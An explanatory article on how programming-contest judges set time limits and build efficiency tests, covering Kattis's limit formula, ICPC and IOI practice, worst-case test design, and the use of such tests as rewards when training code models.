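# Time limits and efficiency tests in judging code: from programming contests to reinforcement learning

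## Why does running time count as part of correctness?

In competitive programming, people write short programs to solve stated problems, and an automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests. Each test is an input that the contestant cannot see, paired with a known right output. A program earns credit only if it prints the right output on every test and finishes each test within a time limit. If the limit is two seconds, a program that takes a minute to print the right number fails, just as one that prints the wrong number does. Researchers who train language models to write code have adopted these problems, along with their tests and time limits, because the programs can be judged without a human.

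Contests of this kind began in the 1970s, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which describes a DeepMind system that writes contest programs. Teams or individuals usually get five to ten problems and about three hours. The paper reports that the annual International Collegiate Programming Contest drew almost 60,000 students from more than 3,000 universities, and that Codeforces, a popular contest website, held weekly contests with tens of thousands of participants. Contests of this size need automatic marking.

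### Problems, tests and verdicts

A problem statement usually presents the task through a story. It then specifies the input and output formats, the largest input the program must handle, and one or more sample inputs with their outputs. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a contest problem as a statement, a set of public tests and a set of private tests, where each test pairs an input with its expected output. Contestants see the statement and the public tests. Their program solves the problem if and only if it receives the verdict "accepted" on every private test.

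Kattis (2017), a judging platform for contests, describes its procedure in a guide for teams. Kattis compiles the program and runs it on the first test. If the program runs past the time limit, Kattis stops it and returns time limit exceeded (TLE). If the program crashes or uses too much memory, the verdict is run time error. Kattis checks the output only if the program ends normally and in time, and if the output is incorrect, the verdict is wrong answer. If the program passes, Kattis restarts it on the next test. Judging ends at the first failure, which becomes the verdict, and a program that passes every test is accepted. Other judges use slightly different verdicts. For example, Fu and colleagues have a separate one for excessive memory use.

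Kattis does not check the output of a program it stops for exceeding the time limit, so a program judged Time Limit Exceeded (TLE) may also be incorrect.

This matters for reading statistics on why programs fail. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating tests for training code models, reports that 14.9% of incorrect programs by human contestants failed by exceeding the time limit (TLE), compared with 30.0% of incorrect programs by three language models from 2024. He and colleagues attribute the gap to skill, because weaker programmers more often write something that works but takes too long. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the human programs answered 800 Codeforces problems, while the models answered a separate collection of 1,253 problems from two websites. Some of the programs with TLE verdicts may also have had wrong output.

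### From input size to running time

Contestants can often predict a TLE before submitting, because the problem statement gives the largest possible input and big O notation describes how a program's step count grows with input size. A program that takes f(n) steps on an input of size n is O(g(n)) if there are positive constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c × g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. A loop that visits each of n items once is O(n). If a second loop inside it runs from the current item to the end of the list, the step count becomes n(n + 1)/2, which never exceeds n², so the program is O(n²). Doubling the input doubles the work of the O(n) program and roughly quadruples the work of the O(n²) one. The constant c accounts for everything else, including how long a single step takes.

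To convert steps into seconds, a contestant needs to know the speed of the judge's machine. The USACO Guide, a study site for the USA Computing Olympiad, gives a conservative estimate of 10⁸ operations a second, possibly closer to 5 × 10⁸ when the operations are fast. The Olympiad's limit is 2 seconds for C++ programs and 4 seconds for Java and Python programs, which run more slowly. The guide uses such figures to derive safe input sizes of up to about 7,500 items for an O(n²) program, 500,000 for O(n log n) (the usual running time of sorting), and 5 million for O(n). A program that goes through every subset of its input can handle only about 20 items.

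Contestants also use these figures to guess the intended algorithm from the input bound, meaning the method the problem's author means to accept, or any method of similar efficiency. A bound of 200,000, for example, all but rules out an O(n²) solution. A small bound is less informative, since the intended algorithm may be far faster than it needs to be.

### One problem, two algorithms

A problem from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter. The input is a list of n whole numbers, and the task is to multiply every pair and add up the products. For the list 1, 2, 3 the answer is 1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3 = 11. Because the sum can be enormous, the program prints only its remainder after division by 10⁹ + 7. He and colleagues discuss this problem but mislabel it ABC117C; it is problem C of AtCoder Beginner Contest 177. AtCoder sets a limit of 2 seconds and allows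 n to reach 200,000, with each number as large as 10⁹.

The obvious program follows the definition, using one loop to pick the first number of a pair and an inner loop to pick the second, and adding each product to a total. This is called brute force because it tries every possibility. Its output is correct, but it is too slow on large inputs because a list of n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The running times below use the two speeds in the USACO Guide and count each pair as a single step.

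| Length of list | Pairs | Time at 10⁸ steps a second | Time at 5 × 10⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.005 s | 0.001 s |
| 20,000 | 199,990,000 | 2 s | 0.4 s |
| 200,000 | 19,999,900,000 | 200 s | 40 s |

Counting one step per pair underestimates the work, because each pair requires a multiplication, an addition and a remainder. Even at 10⁹ steps a second, the longest list would take 20 seconds, ten times the limit. He and colleagues found exactly this program among the outputs of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for code, and it failed AtCoder's official tests.

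A little algebra removes the inner loop. Squaring the sum of the whole list produces each number times itself once, and each pair of different numbers twice:

(A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ)² = (A₁² + A₂² + … + Aₙ²) + 2 × (sum of products over all pairs)

So the program can add up the numbers and their squares in one pass, subtract the sum of squares from the square of the sum, and halve the result. For 1, 2, 3 that gives 36 − 14 = 22, and half of 22 is 11. This takes O(n) time, or about 200,000 loop iterations, compared with 20 billion for brute force.

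Halving a remainder can give the wrong result. Suppose the problem asked for the remainder after division by 7, and the program had to halve 22. Half of 22 is 11, so the correct remainder is 4. But a program that keeps only remainders holds 1 in place of 22, and half of 1, rounded down, is 0. *from ABC177* reports a wrong answer caused by halving this way. Adding the divisor first whenever the remainder is odd fixes the error, so 1 becomes 8, and half of 8 is 4. The official editorial to problem *C*, by evima, recommends a method that avoids halving. The program multiplies each number by the sum of all the numbers after it and updates that sum with one subtraction at each step.

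In *提出 #16749309* ("Submission #16749309"), CharlotteL used that method in reverse, multiplying each number by the sum of the numbers before it. For 1, 2, 3, the running total is 0, then 2, then 11. AtCoder ran the C++ program on 19 tests and accepted it. The slowest test took 72 milliseconds, less than 4% of the time limit.

Slow code does not always look slow. In Qiita's *ABC177 C*, a contestant describes a Python program for the same problem with only one visible loop. But each round of the loop called Python's built-in sum function, which itself loops, on all the earlier numbers. The number of steps was again close to n², and the verdicts included TLE. The program passed after the contestant rewrote it to avoid the repeated sums.

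### What a finite test can get wrong

Problem setters want to know whether a program's algorithm is efficient enough, which depends on how its running time grows with the size of the input. Judges test this by running the program against a time limit, which they choose by timing their own solutions. They could in principle read the code and count the loop iterations instead, but contests are too large for that, and library calls can contain loops that the reader doesn't see. Nor can any procedure work out the growth rate of every possible program, for the same reason that none can decide whether every program eventually stops.

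Big O describes how running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large and ignores constant factors, whereas a timed test uses an input of one fixed size and its result includes those factors. A program that takes 1,000 × n steps is O(n), yet it is slower than a program that takes n² steps on every input shorter than 1,000. No finite set of timings can prove which kind of program produced them, but a judge can make the inputs large enough, and the limit generous enough, to separate the two kinds clearly in practice. On the pair-sum problem, a one-pass program is far faster than brute force at 200,000 numbers, but at 1,000 both finish almost instantly.

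Slow programs can pass if the tests are too small or the time limit is too loose. The brute-force program by Qwen2.5-Coder failed AtCoder's tests but passed the tests for the same problem in TACO, a public collection of coding problems, because TACO's lists were short. Li and colleagues named this error a slow positive: a program that gives the right output and passes all the tests even though its algorithm is too slow. They distinguished it from a false positive, a program that passes even though it gives wrong output on some valid input. He and colleagues use "false positive" for both, but the distinction is useful because the two errors need different remedies. A larger list exposes a slow pair-sum program but may not expose one that mishandles a special case, such as a list of only two numbers.

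A time limit can also reject a program that deserves acceptance, which is a false negative. The USACO Guide warns that under a tight limit even a program with the intended complexity may receive TLE because its constant factor is too high. For example, a program might go through all ordered triples of items where unordered triples would do. Both versions are O(n³), but the ordered one does six times the work. The choice of language has a similar effect, and Li and colleagues note that some of the harder problems are solvable only in faster languages such as C++. A correct program can also time out because the machine is busy. Some false negatives have causes other than time. He and colleagues describe a correct program for a simple division problem that failed in TACO because the checker compared the printed digits character by character without allowing for rounding.

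### The same tests as a reward

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, uses almost the same machinery. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, describe the basic loop. The model writes a program, the training system runs it on hidden tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment for executing and timing code), and the model gets a reward if the program passes. He and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 for anything else, and trained with GRPO, a method that scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. In Fu and colleagues' version, an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of 32 attempts pass, each pass scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes programs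 like the passing ones more likely and programs like the failing ones less likely. He and colleagues point out that submitting every attempt to the contest website's own judge would take far too long, so the score depends on the tests in the training set and the machine that runs them. If the tests use only short lists, the brute-force pair-sum program passes and gets the same +1.7 as the one-pass program, and if the machine stalls long enough for the one-pass program to exceed the time limit, that program gets −0.6.

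## How do judges turn reference solutions into a time limit?

Judges set a time limit by timing reference solutions, which are programs whose verdicts they already know. They write several for each problem, some using the intended algorithm and others deliberately too slow, and look for a limit that separates the two groups. *Managing Code Evolution* (Andersson, Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), a bachelor's thesis done in collaboration with Kattis, describes how the platform can run all of these solutions on the judging hardware and compute the limit from the measured times. The problem then does not depend on the speed of any particular machine.

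Kattis documents this procedure in its problem package format. A problem package is a folder with everything a judging system needs for one problem, including the statement, the hidden tests and the reference solutions. Problem authors sort the reference solutions into subfolders by expected verdict. A package must contain at least one accepted solution, but solutions that are too slow are optional.

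### The rule and its arithmetic

Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a draft labelled 2023-07, defines the limit through two measured times. T_ac is the time of the slowest accepted reference, and T_tle is the time of the fastest reference that the authors marked as too slow. The limit L must satisfy two conditions:

2.0 × T_ac ≤ L

1.5 × L ≤ T_tle

The factor of 2.0 is a safety margin for correct programs that are slower than any the judges wrote, and the factor of 1.5 guards against slow programs that are faster than any they wrote. If the problem's authors do not state a limit, the default is the smallest whole multiple of the "time resolution" that satisfies both conditions. The resolution is 1.0 second unless the authors change it. If no multiple fits, the package has an error.

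Suppose the slowest accepted reference solution takes 1.3 seconds and the fastest one that should time out takes 9 seconds. The first condition requires a limit of at least 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 seconds, and the second allows at most 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 seconds. The smallest whole number in that range is 3, so the limit is 3 seconds.

Suppose a judge rewrites the slow program so that it takes only 4.0 seconds. The permitted range shrinks to 2.6–2.67 seconds, which contains no whole number, so the package fails. At a resolution of 0.1 seconds, a limit of 2.6 works, because 1.5 × 2.6 is 3.9, below 4.0. If the slow program takes 3.5 seconds, the second condition caps the limit at 2.33 seconds, below the 2.6 that the first requires, so no limit works at any resolution.

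| Slowest accepted | Fastest too slow | Permitted range | Limit at 1 s resolution | Limit at 0.1 s resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 9 s | 2.6 to 6 s | 3 s | 2.6 s |
| 1.3 s | 4.0 s | 2.6 to 2.67 s | none | 2.6 s |
| 1.3 s | 3.5 s | empty | none | none |
| 1.3 s | no such reference | 2.6 s and up | 3 s | 2.6 s |

The general condition follows from multiplying the first inequality by 1.5, which gives 3 × T_ac ≤ 1.5 × L. Since 1.5 × L cannot exceed T_tle, a limit can exist only if

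T_tle ≥ 3 × T_ac

So the fastest too-slow reference must take at least three times as long as the slowest accepted one. If it does, a limit of exactly 2 × T_ac satisfies both conditions, provided the resolution allows that value. Rounding the limit up makes the requirement stricter, especially for fast programs. With a resolution of 1 second, an accepted time of 1.3 seconds gives a limit of 3 seconds, so the slow program must take at least 4.5 seconds, about 3.5 times as long. An accepted time of 0.1 seconds gives a limit of 1 second, so the slow program must take at least 1.5 seconds, or 15 times as long.

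The default is the strictest limit that the conditions and the resolution allow. In the first example, any limit from 2.6 to 6 seconds would be valid, and the default is 3. To be more lenient, an author can raise the first factor from 2.0 to 4, which requires at least 5.2 seconds and yields a limit of 6. Authors can also lower either factor, though not below 1. For the references at 1.3 and 3.5 seconds, lowering the first factor to 1.5 produces a valid limit of 2 seconds, but a correct program then has to finish within about 1.5 times the time of the judges' slowest one. The required ratio between the two reference times is always the product of the two factors, so authors can reduce it only by giving up some of the safety margin on one side of the limit.

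### Why a ratio and not a number of seconds

Authors may also state the limit directly, as long as it meets both conditions. Kattis advises them to avoid this "whenever practical", because multipliers are more future-proof than absolute limits. In the first example, a machine four times as fast would run the accepted reference in 0.325 seconds and the slow one in 2.25 seconds. The slow program would then pass under a fixed limit of 3 seconds, but fail under a recomputed limit of 1 second.

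When Codeforces upgraded its judging servers, it kept the old time limits for existing problems. Unless someone has updated a problem's package since then, Codeforces doubles the measured running time, so a program that takes 400 milliseconds counts as taking 800. This works if the new servers are about twice as fast on every program. Timing the reference solutions again avoids that assumption, but it is only possible if someone kept them. If a dataset includes a problem's tests and time limit but not its reference solutions, its users can't time those solutions to adjust the limit to their own machines.

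Recomputing the limit on a faster machine can make a valid package invalid, because the resolution to which the limit is rounded up stays the same. Suppose an accepted reference takes 1.3 seconds and a slow one takes 5 seconds. The limit is 3 seconds, and the slow program takes longer than the required 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 seconds. On a machine twice as fast, the times are 0.65 and 2.5 seconds. The limit rounds up to 2 seconds, so the slow program would need to take at least 3, and the package is now invalid even though the ratio between the programs' times hasn't changed. A finer resolution fixes this as long as the judge can measure time that finely. Kattis asks judging systems to warn when a problem states a limit more precisely than their timers can resolve.

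### When nobody supplies a slow program

If a package has no too-slow reference solution, Kattis treats T_tle as infinite. Every limit then satisfies the second condition, so the package can be valid even if brute force passes every test.

This could happen with the pair-sum problem from the previous section. Suppose the problem's authors had tested lists of at most 20,000 numbers, a tenth of the real maximum. The one-pass program finishes almost instantly, so the limit is 1 second. Brute force takes 0.4 seconds at the faster of the two speeds in the USACO Guide, so it passes. If the authors had included the brute-force program as a too-slow reference, the system would have required it to run for at least 1.5 seconds and reported an error. They would have learned from the error that the tests were too small, but not how to build better ones.

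Even with such a reference, the check covers only the slow programs that the judges thought of and wrote well. If the only one is a quadratic Python program that takes 60 seconds, the time limit may seem to rule out quadratic solutions even though a contestant's quadratic C++ program finishes in one second. Judges therefore benefit from writing the slow algorithm as efficiently as they can, in the fastest language allowed.

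Judges should take the opposite approach with accepted references, where including a somewhat clumsy one helps. The USACO Guide gives two ways of looping over triples, one six times slower than the other. If the faster one takes 0.5 seconds and is the only accepted reference, the limit is 1 second, and the slower one, at 3 seconds, is rejected. If the judges add the slower one as a second accepted reference, the limit becomes 6 seconds, and every too-slow reference must take at least 9 seconds.

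The judges therefore decide which programs should pass when they sort their solutions into folders. They use the formula only to check that a time limit can enforce that decision with room to spare. If they leave a borderline program out of both folders, the package may validate, but contestants who write something similar could get either verdict.

### Older factors, and how far the new ones have spread

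The factors 2.0 and 1.5 are recent. The legacy version of Kattis' *Problem Package Format* has a "time multiplier" of 5 and a "time safety margin" of 2, and no field for stating a limit in seconds. It gives no formula for these numbers, but if they work like the newer pair, the limit was at least five times the slowest accepted time, and a too-slow reference had to take at least twice the limit. The too-slow reference therefore had to take at least 10 times as long as the slowest accepted one, instead of 3 times. An accepted time of 1.3 seconds would have given a limit of at least 6.5 seconds and required a slow reference to run for at least 13, so the pair at 1.3 and 9 seconds, which gets a 3-second limit under the newer rule, would have failed.

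On that reading, the change made limits stricter for contestants and let judges set problems where the slow algorithm is only three or four times slower than the intended one. The choice of accepted references also matters more, because a factor of 2 often can't make up for judges submitting only one fast C++ solution, as a factor of 5 could.

Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) lists the changed multipliers and the option of an explicit limit under a version dated September 2025. But Kattis' *Problem Package Format Specification* calls the legacy format the current one and says the draft is "not yet widely supported". It tells people writing official ICPC problems to rely on a smaller subset of the legacy format unless their technical staff agree to more. Kattis also says its own checking tools do not yet implement many of the draft's changes. Many contests have probably continued to use the older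 multipliers, or limits that the judges picked by hand.

### What the main contests do

The same page lists two other judging systems that support the package format, PC² and DOMjudge. DOMjudge (2024) tells teams that a program exceeding the time limit may be stuck in a loop or not efficient enough.

At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, each problem has a time limit in seconds that applies to each test separately (ICPC, 2025). Adding tests therefore makes a problem stricter only if one of the new tests is harder than the rest. The ICPC Asia Regional's *Judging Notes* (2024), from a contest in Hong Kong, give the same rule.

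The notes also describe how a program with a fast algorithm can exceed the limit. In an interactive problem, the program exchanges messages with a judge program. If it does not send its buffered output, both programs wait for each other until the time runs out. The judge program's own running time does not count towards the limit.

ICPC's published rules specify who must have solved the problem, but not a safety margin for the time limit. For the 2026 World Finals, ICPC promises that the judges will have solved every problem in at least two of three language groups: Java or Kotlin, C or C++, and Python 3. The judges can meet this requirement with solutions in only Java and C++, so it does not guarantee that they solved a given problem in Python. *Judging Details 2021* (2022), the notes for an ICPC contest in Japan, states explicitly that the judges solved every problem in C++ and Java but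 do not guarantee that every problem can be solved in Python.

A limit in seconds is useful to contestants only if they know roughly how fast the judge's machine is. ICPC's *Programming Environment* for the 2026 finals says that submissions will run on a dedicated machine that is as identical as possible to the teams' own and at least as powerful. A team can therefore time its program on a large input before submitting, and the judge's time should be about the same or lower, apart from variation between runs. The ICPC North America Championship's *Technical Notes* (2025) describe the judges' machine only as "similar to, but not necessarily identical to" a team's, and for that reason ask contestants not to use instructions aimed at a particular processor. This request probably also makes it easier to set a limit that rejects quadratic programs, since such instructions can make one several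 times faster than the judges' version.

The 2025 *Contest Rules* of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, say that time and memory limits are generous in general, "for example, double those required by the expected solution". Kattis also uses a factor of 2, but applies it to the slowest program the judges want to accept. If the expected solution takes 0.8 seconds and the slowest acceptable program takes 1.3, the limit is 1.6 seconds with the IOI's example factor and 2.6 seconds with Kattis' method.

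Codeforces lets its users write problems, and their customs are less formal. In a forum thread started by w0rth_it, one user recommends writing a C++ solution and setting the limit to at least twice its running time. Another suggests about three times the running time of the model solution, assuming the author optimized it fairly well, and a tighter limit if the aim is to cut off slower solutions. These are individual opinions, not Codeforces policy, but like the formal rules, they start from a program's measured running time and multiply it by a small factor.

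### One limit for every language?

The same algorithm usually takes longer in Python than in C++, so the language of the slowest accepted reference can matter as much as its algorithm. Suppose the intended algorithm takes 0.2 seconds in C++ and 1.3 seconds in Python. If the judges write only the C++ version, the Kattis rule gives a limit of 1 second and the Python program fails. If they add the Python version, the limit is 3 seconds and the Python program passes, but C++ programs get fifteen times as long as the intended algorithm needs. The package is then valid only if a slow algorithm written in C++ takes at least 4.5 seconds, more than twenty times as long as the intended algorithm does in C++.

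When Python is k times slower than C++ on the intended algorithm, a shared limit works only if the slow C++ program takes at least 3k times as long as the fast one. If the gap between the two C++ programs is narrow, there may be no limit that is fair to Python and still rejects slow C++.

One solution is to set a separate limit for each language, as the USA Computing Olympiad does. Codeforces also adjusts limits automatically for some languages, according to UC Riverside's *Guidelines of the Online Judge System*, which is for students who submit course assignments through Codeforces. The instructors still guarantee only that a reasonable algorithm in C++ will finish in time, so they recommend C++.

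Other judges give no extra time. On the practice site oj.uz, *Kitchen Batch* has a 1-second limit, and Python and Java get no additional time or memory, unlike in the official contest. The same Python program could therefore be accepted in the contest and rejected on oj.uz.

The argument for multipliers is that a contest should test the choice of algorithm, so a student who finds the right one shouldn't fail because their school teaches Python. One objection is that contestants can choose C++. Another is that no single multiplier suits every Python program. A program that spends its time in a built-in function like sum runs much closer to the speed of C++ than one that loops over the items itself. A multiplier large enough for the loop gives the program using sum extra time, perhaps enough for a quadratic algorithm to pass.

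At the ICPC World Finals, Python programs run on PyPy, an alternative to the standard Python interpreter that is usually much faster on loops. The memory limit is the same for every language and includes the interpreter or runtime environment, so Java and Python programs have somewhat less memory for their data.

### Generous or tight

A tight limit is meant to reject slow algorithms even when their code is highly optimized. Someone replying to w0rth_it warns that doubling the ideal limit could let an O(n²/16) program pass where the intended algorithm is O(n√n). The O(n²/16) program is presumably a quadratic one that handles about sixteen items per step.

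The arithmetic supports the warning for some input sizes. If every step took equally long, the quadratic program would be √n/16 times slower than the intended one, or 15 times slower for n = 57,600. But the intended algorithm is often more complicated, and if each of its steps takes five times as long, the quadratic program is only 3 times slower. If the intended program takes 1 second and the quadratic one takes 3, the only limit that meets both Kattis conditions is 2 seconds, and doubling it to 4 lets the quadratic program pass.

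A generous limit protects contestants who have the right algorithm but slower code than the judges. Judges tend to be experienced programmers who have had weeks to polish their solutions, while contestants have a few hours. A reply in the same thread mentions a Romanian selection problem, with n up to 100,000, where solutions using a treap earned only 20 points. A treap is a search tree that uses randomness to stay balanced, and its operations take O(log n) time on average but with a large constant factor. According to the reply's writer, nobody would have predicted the running time from the algorithm alone. This is one person's recollection, but it is a good reason to time an accepted solution of each kind that contestants are likely to write.

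The harm done by wrongly rejecting a program depends on the scoring. At the Olympiad in Informatics, judges divide each task into subtasks worth a share of the points, and the UC Riverside course gives points for each test passed, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some points. At the ICPC World Finals, a rejected program earns nothing, and each rejection adds 20 minutes to the team's total time if the team later solves the problem. Wrong rejections therefore do more harm at the World Finals, which is a reason for a generous limit, but a slow program that passes also earns full credit, which is a reason for a tight one.

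The choice matters mainly when the algorithms' running times are close, and another reply suggests raising the maximum input size to separate them. On the pair-sum problem at full size, one program takes 72 milliseconds and brute force takes 40 seconds or more, so any limit from 1 to 20 seconds would satisfy both Kattis conditions and give both programs the right verdict.

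## How is a test built so that only the intended algorithm finishes in time?

A time limit rejects a slow program only if the program exceeds it on at least one hidden test. The problem's author therefore needs inputs that make every algorithm they want to reject take much longer than the intended one. The pair-sum problem was an easy case because brute force checks every pair whatever the numbers are, so any long enough list works. In many other problems, the slow program's running time also depends on how the input is arranged.

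### Maximum size

Suppose a program takes n²/2 steps on n items, the judge's machine performs 10⁹ steps a second, and the limit is 2 seconds. The program has time for 2 × 10⁹ steps, so it fails once n² exceeds 4 × 10⁹, or n exceeds about 63,000. In practice, authors include a maximum-size test, whose input is as large as the problem statement allows, say 200,000 items, although a test slightly above 63,000 would in theory be enough to fail this program.

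One reason is that 10⁹ steps a second is only an estimate, and some quadratic programs run much faster. *A Systematic Study of Time Limit Exceeded Errors in Online Programming Assignments* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python program that searches a string for the letters "AB". At each position it copies the rest of the string and checks whether the copy starts with "AB", so it copies about n²/2 characters in total. But computers copy memory in large blocks. If the machine copies 10¹⁰ characters a second, the program needs only 0.2 seconds for a string of 63,000 characters and reaches the 2-second limit at 200,000.

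A larger input also widens the gap between the two algorithms. An O(n log n) program takes about n × log₂ n steps, so a program that takes n²/2 steps needs 2,000 times as many at 63,000 items and 5,700 times as many at 200,000. A wide gap makes it easier to satisfy the Kattis rule and gives the author more freedom in choosing the limit.

Some problems have no single largest input. Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *STAB*, a paper on generating efficiency tests from problem statements, that a bound such as N × M ≤ 10⁶ prevents a test author from maximizing N and M separately. Their system uses a constraint solver to find a large valid combination, but several combinations can be equally large. If N and M are the rows and columns of a grid, a million cells could mean 1,000 rows of 1,000 or 100,000 rows of 10. A program that compares every pair of rows cell by cell takes about N²M/2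 steps, which is 5 × 10⁸ for the square grid and 5 × 10¹⁰ for the tall one, so an author who tests only the square grid accepts that program.

The running time of some algorithms depends only on the size of the input. In a task from the 2013 Asia-Pacific Informatics Olympiad, contestants wrote tests to make given shortest-path programs run too long. One of the programs used the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which always takes V³ steps on a network of V points. USACO Guide's *Part 1* solves this subtask with 101 points and no connections between them. The program then takes 1,030,301 steps, while 100 points would take exactly a million.

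### Worst-case structure

He et al. use a tree to show why a large input is often not enough to make a slow program time out. In a rooted tree, every node except the root has one parent, and here each connection has a length. The task is to add up the distances from every node to the root. The slow program walks up to the root from each node in turn, adding the lengths as it goes, so its number of steps is the sum of the depths of all the nodes.

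The simplest way to generate a large tree is to add nodes one at a time, attaching each to a random earlier node. The expected depth of the k-th node is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1), which grows only logarithmically with k. With 200,000 nodes the average depth is about 12, so the slow program takes about 2.4 million steps and finishes in a few milliseconds.

Now suppose the tree is a chain, in which every node except the last has one child. The depths are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 199,999. They add up to about 2 × 10¹⁰, so the slow program needs about 20 seconds at 10⁹ steps a second. Both trees have the maximum size, but the slow program does about 8,500 times as much work on the chain. The chain is a worst-case test: its structure, not only its size, makes a particular slow algorithm take as long as possible. The intended algorithm starts at the root and computes each node's distance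 by adding one length to its parent's distance, so it takes 200,000 steps on either tree.

A chain can also make programs fail even when they use the intended algorithm. Lim and colleagues list it as the worst case for programs that explore a tree by recursion, where a function calls itself once for every level. On this chain the calls go 200,000 deep, and each unfinished call uses part of a memory area called the stack. The sandbox for judging generated programs in *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allows 256 MB of stack, or about 1,300 bytes per call, which is enough for most C++ programs. The standard Python interpreter stops after about 1,000 nested calls unless the program raises that limit. Judges who include a chain should decide whether handling deep recursion is part of the task and, if it isn't, make the stack large enough.

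Other algorithms have other worst cases. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, splits the remaining items into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each part in the same way. On 200,000 items in random order, it makes between 4 and 5 million comparisons. But if it always picks the first item and the list is already sorted, one part is empty each time, so each round removes only the pivot and the total rises to about 20 billion. Zhang and colleagues use this example to explain why contestants who test their programs on large random inputs often fail to find out why the programs were too slow.

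Even a library function can have a bad case. The USACO Guide lists Java's built-in sort for arrays of plain numbers as O(n²), although the inputs that make it quadratic are more elaborate than a sorted list. An author who includes such an input rejects contestants whose only mistake was to trust the library. Whether that is fair depends on what the contest is meant to teach, but the author should at least make the choice deliberately. Judges can't prepare tests against a contestant's own hash function or shortcut, because the inputs that break it depend on the exact function, as Forišek (2006) argues in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*.

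### Inputs that prevent an early exit

Many slow programs stop as soon as they find the answer, which on random inputs often happens almost at once. Suppose a program looks for a pattern of 100,000 letters in a text of 200,000. At each of the 100,001 possible positions, it compares letter by letter until it finds a mismatch. If the letters are random, the first letter usually doesn't match, so the program makes only about 104,000 comparisons. If the text and the pattern consist entirely of the letter "a", it never finds a mismatch and makes about 10¹⁰ comparisons, which takes 10 seconds. The best-known fast algorithms for this task take a number of steps proportional to the combined length of the text and the pattern, here 300,000.

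The order of the input can matter too. The shortest-path task from the Asia-Pacific Olympiad also included a program based on the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which goes through the list of connections in rounds, updating the distance to each point. It needs at most V − 1 rounds for V points. The task's version had a small optimization, but the USACO Guide notes that a test can still force the full number of steps. A common optimization is to stop after a round that changes nothing. Suppose 1,001 points are connected in a line. If the input lists the connections in order from the starting point, the first round finds every distance, the second changes nothing, and the program stops after 2,000 steps. If the input lists them in reverse order, each round settles only one more point, and the program takes a million steps.

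In some problems, the author can't prevent an early exit. Forišek describes one, used in several contests, that asks for the shortest string of digits containing every possible code of a given length. The intended solution uses a theorem about paths in networks, but a program that extends the string one digit at a time, and backs up when it gets stuck, earned full marks. It soon finds a correct string because so many exist, and the author can't make them rarer because the input consists only of the number of digits and the length of the code. Forišek calls it a bad problem, and the sensible response is to choose a different one.

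### Many cases in one file

A single input can be too small to show any difference in speed. To check whether a number near 10⁹ is prime, a simple program tries each possible divisor up to the square root and stops at the first one that divides it. On 2³⁰ it stops after one division. On 10⁹ + 7, which is prime, it tries about 31,600 divisors, but this still takes only a fraction of a millisecond. The test's author can put many numbers into one file and set one time limit for the whole file. With 320,000 primes of this size, the simple program needs 10¹⁰ divisions, which take at least 10 seconds. A faster method that needs one or two hundred multiplications per number finishes in well under a second.

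One test plan from CodeChef, an Indian contest site, includes a file of 320,000 cases, all with the number 2⁵⁴ × 7, to slow down programs that repeatedly divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The plan's author remarks that an earlier file serves this purpose better because dividing by 2 is faster than dividing by 3.

Many small cases also slow down programs that do a fixed amount of work per case. Zhang and colleagues mention needless calls to memset, a function that fills a block of memory. A contestant might clear an array of 100,000 entries before every case, even if the case contains a single number. Clearing the array once takes almost no time, but with 200,000 tiny cases the program clears 2 × 10¹⁰ entries.

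If the statement limits only the number of cases and the size of each, the largest possible file may be too big for any program. Fu, Yang and colleagues reproduce a problem with up to 2,000 cases of up to 100,000 numbers each. Together that would be 200 million numbers, or about 2 gigabytes of text. The statement therefore also caps the total at 2 million numbers, and the author has to choose how to spend them:

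| How the file uses 2 million numbers | Steps for a program that takes n²/2 per case | Entries cleared at 100,000 per case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cases of 100,000 | 10¹¹ | 2 million |
| 2,000 cases of 1,000 | 10⁹ | 200 million |

At 10⁹ steps a second, the quadratic program takes 100 seconds on the file with 20 cases but only 1 second on the file with 2,000, so an author who writes only the second file might accept the program. Clearing 200 million entries probably takes well under a second, so a program with the wasteful array would pass. To reject that program, the author would have to allow many more cases.

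### Input, output and memory

A large input takes time to read, and an author can easily reject programs for reading it slowly. Zhang and colleagues list inefficient input and output among the causes of TLE verdicts. Reading time also reduces the ratio between the programs' running times. Suppose the intended program computes for 0.1 seconds and the slow one for 1 second, a ratio of 10. If both spend another second reading the input, they take 1.1 and 2 seconds, and the ratio falls to 1.8, too small for the Kattis rule. A smaller input can then separate the programs better, provided that computing time shrinks more slowly than reading time. Alternatively, the author can allow the faster input functions that each language offers and use them in the reference solutions.

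Printing output also takes time, and judging systems usually cap its size. Kattis gives 8 MiB as a typical default. A million ten-digit numbers on separate lines take 11 million bytes, which is over that limit. If a problem asked contestants to print every pair in a list, every correct program would need quadratic time just to print the answer. Asking for one number, as the pair-sum problem does, avoids this.

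Problem authors can also reject inefficient programs by limiting memory. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for judges of ICPC contests, puts the usual memory limit at 2 GB. Some quadratic programs store a table with an entry for every pair of items. At 4 bytes per entry, a full table for 23,170 items just fits in 2 GiB. On 30,000 items such a program runs out of memory, although n²/2 steps would take less than half a second. A lower memory limit rejects more of these programs, but it affects Java and Python programs most. In practice, time limits reject more programs than memory limits do. In a sample of about 2.7 million Codeforces submissions, Zhang and colleagues counted 432,000 verdicts for exceeding the time limit and 67,000 for exceeding the memory limit.

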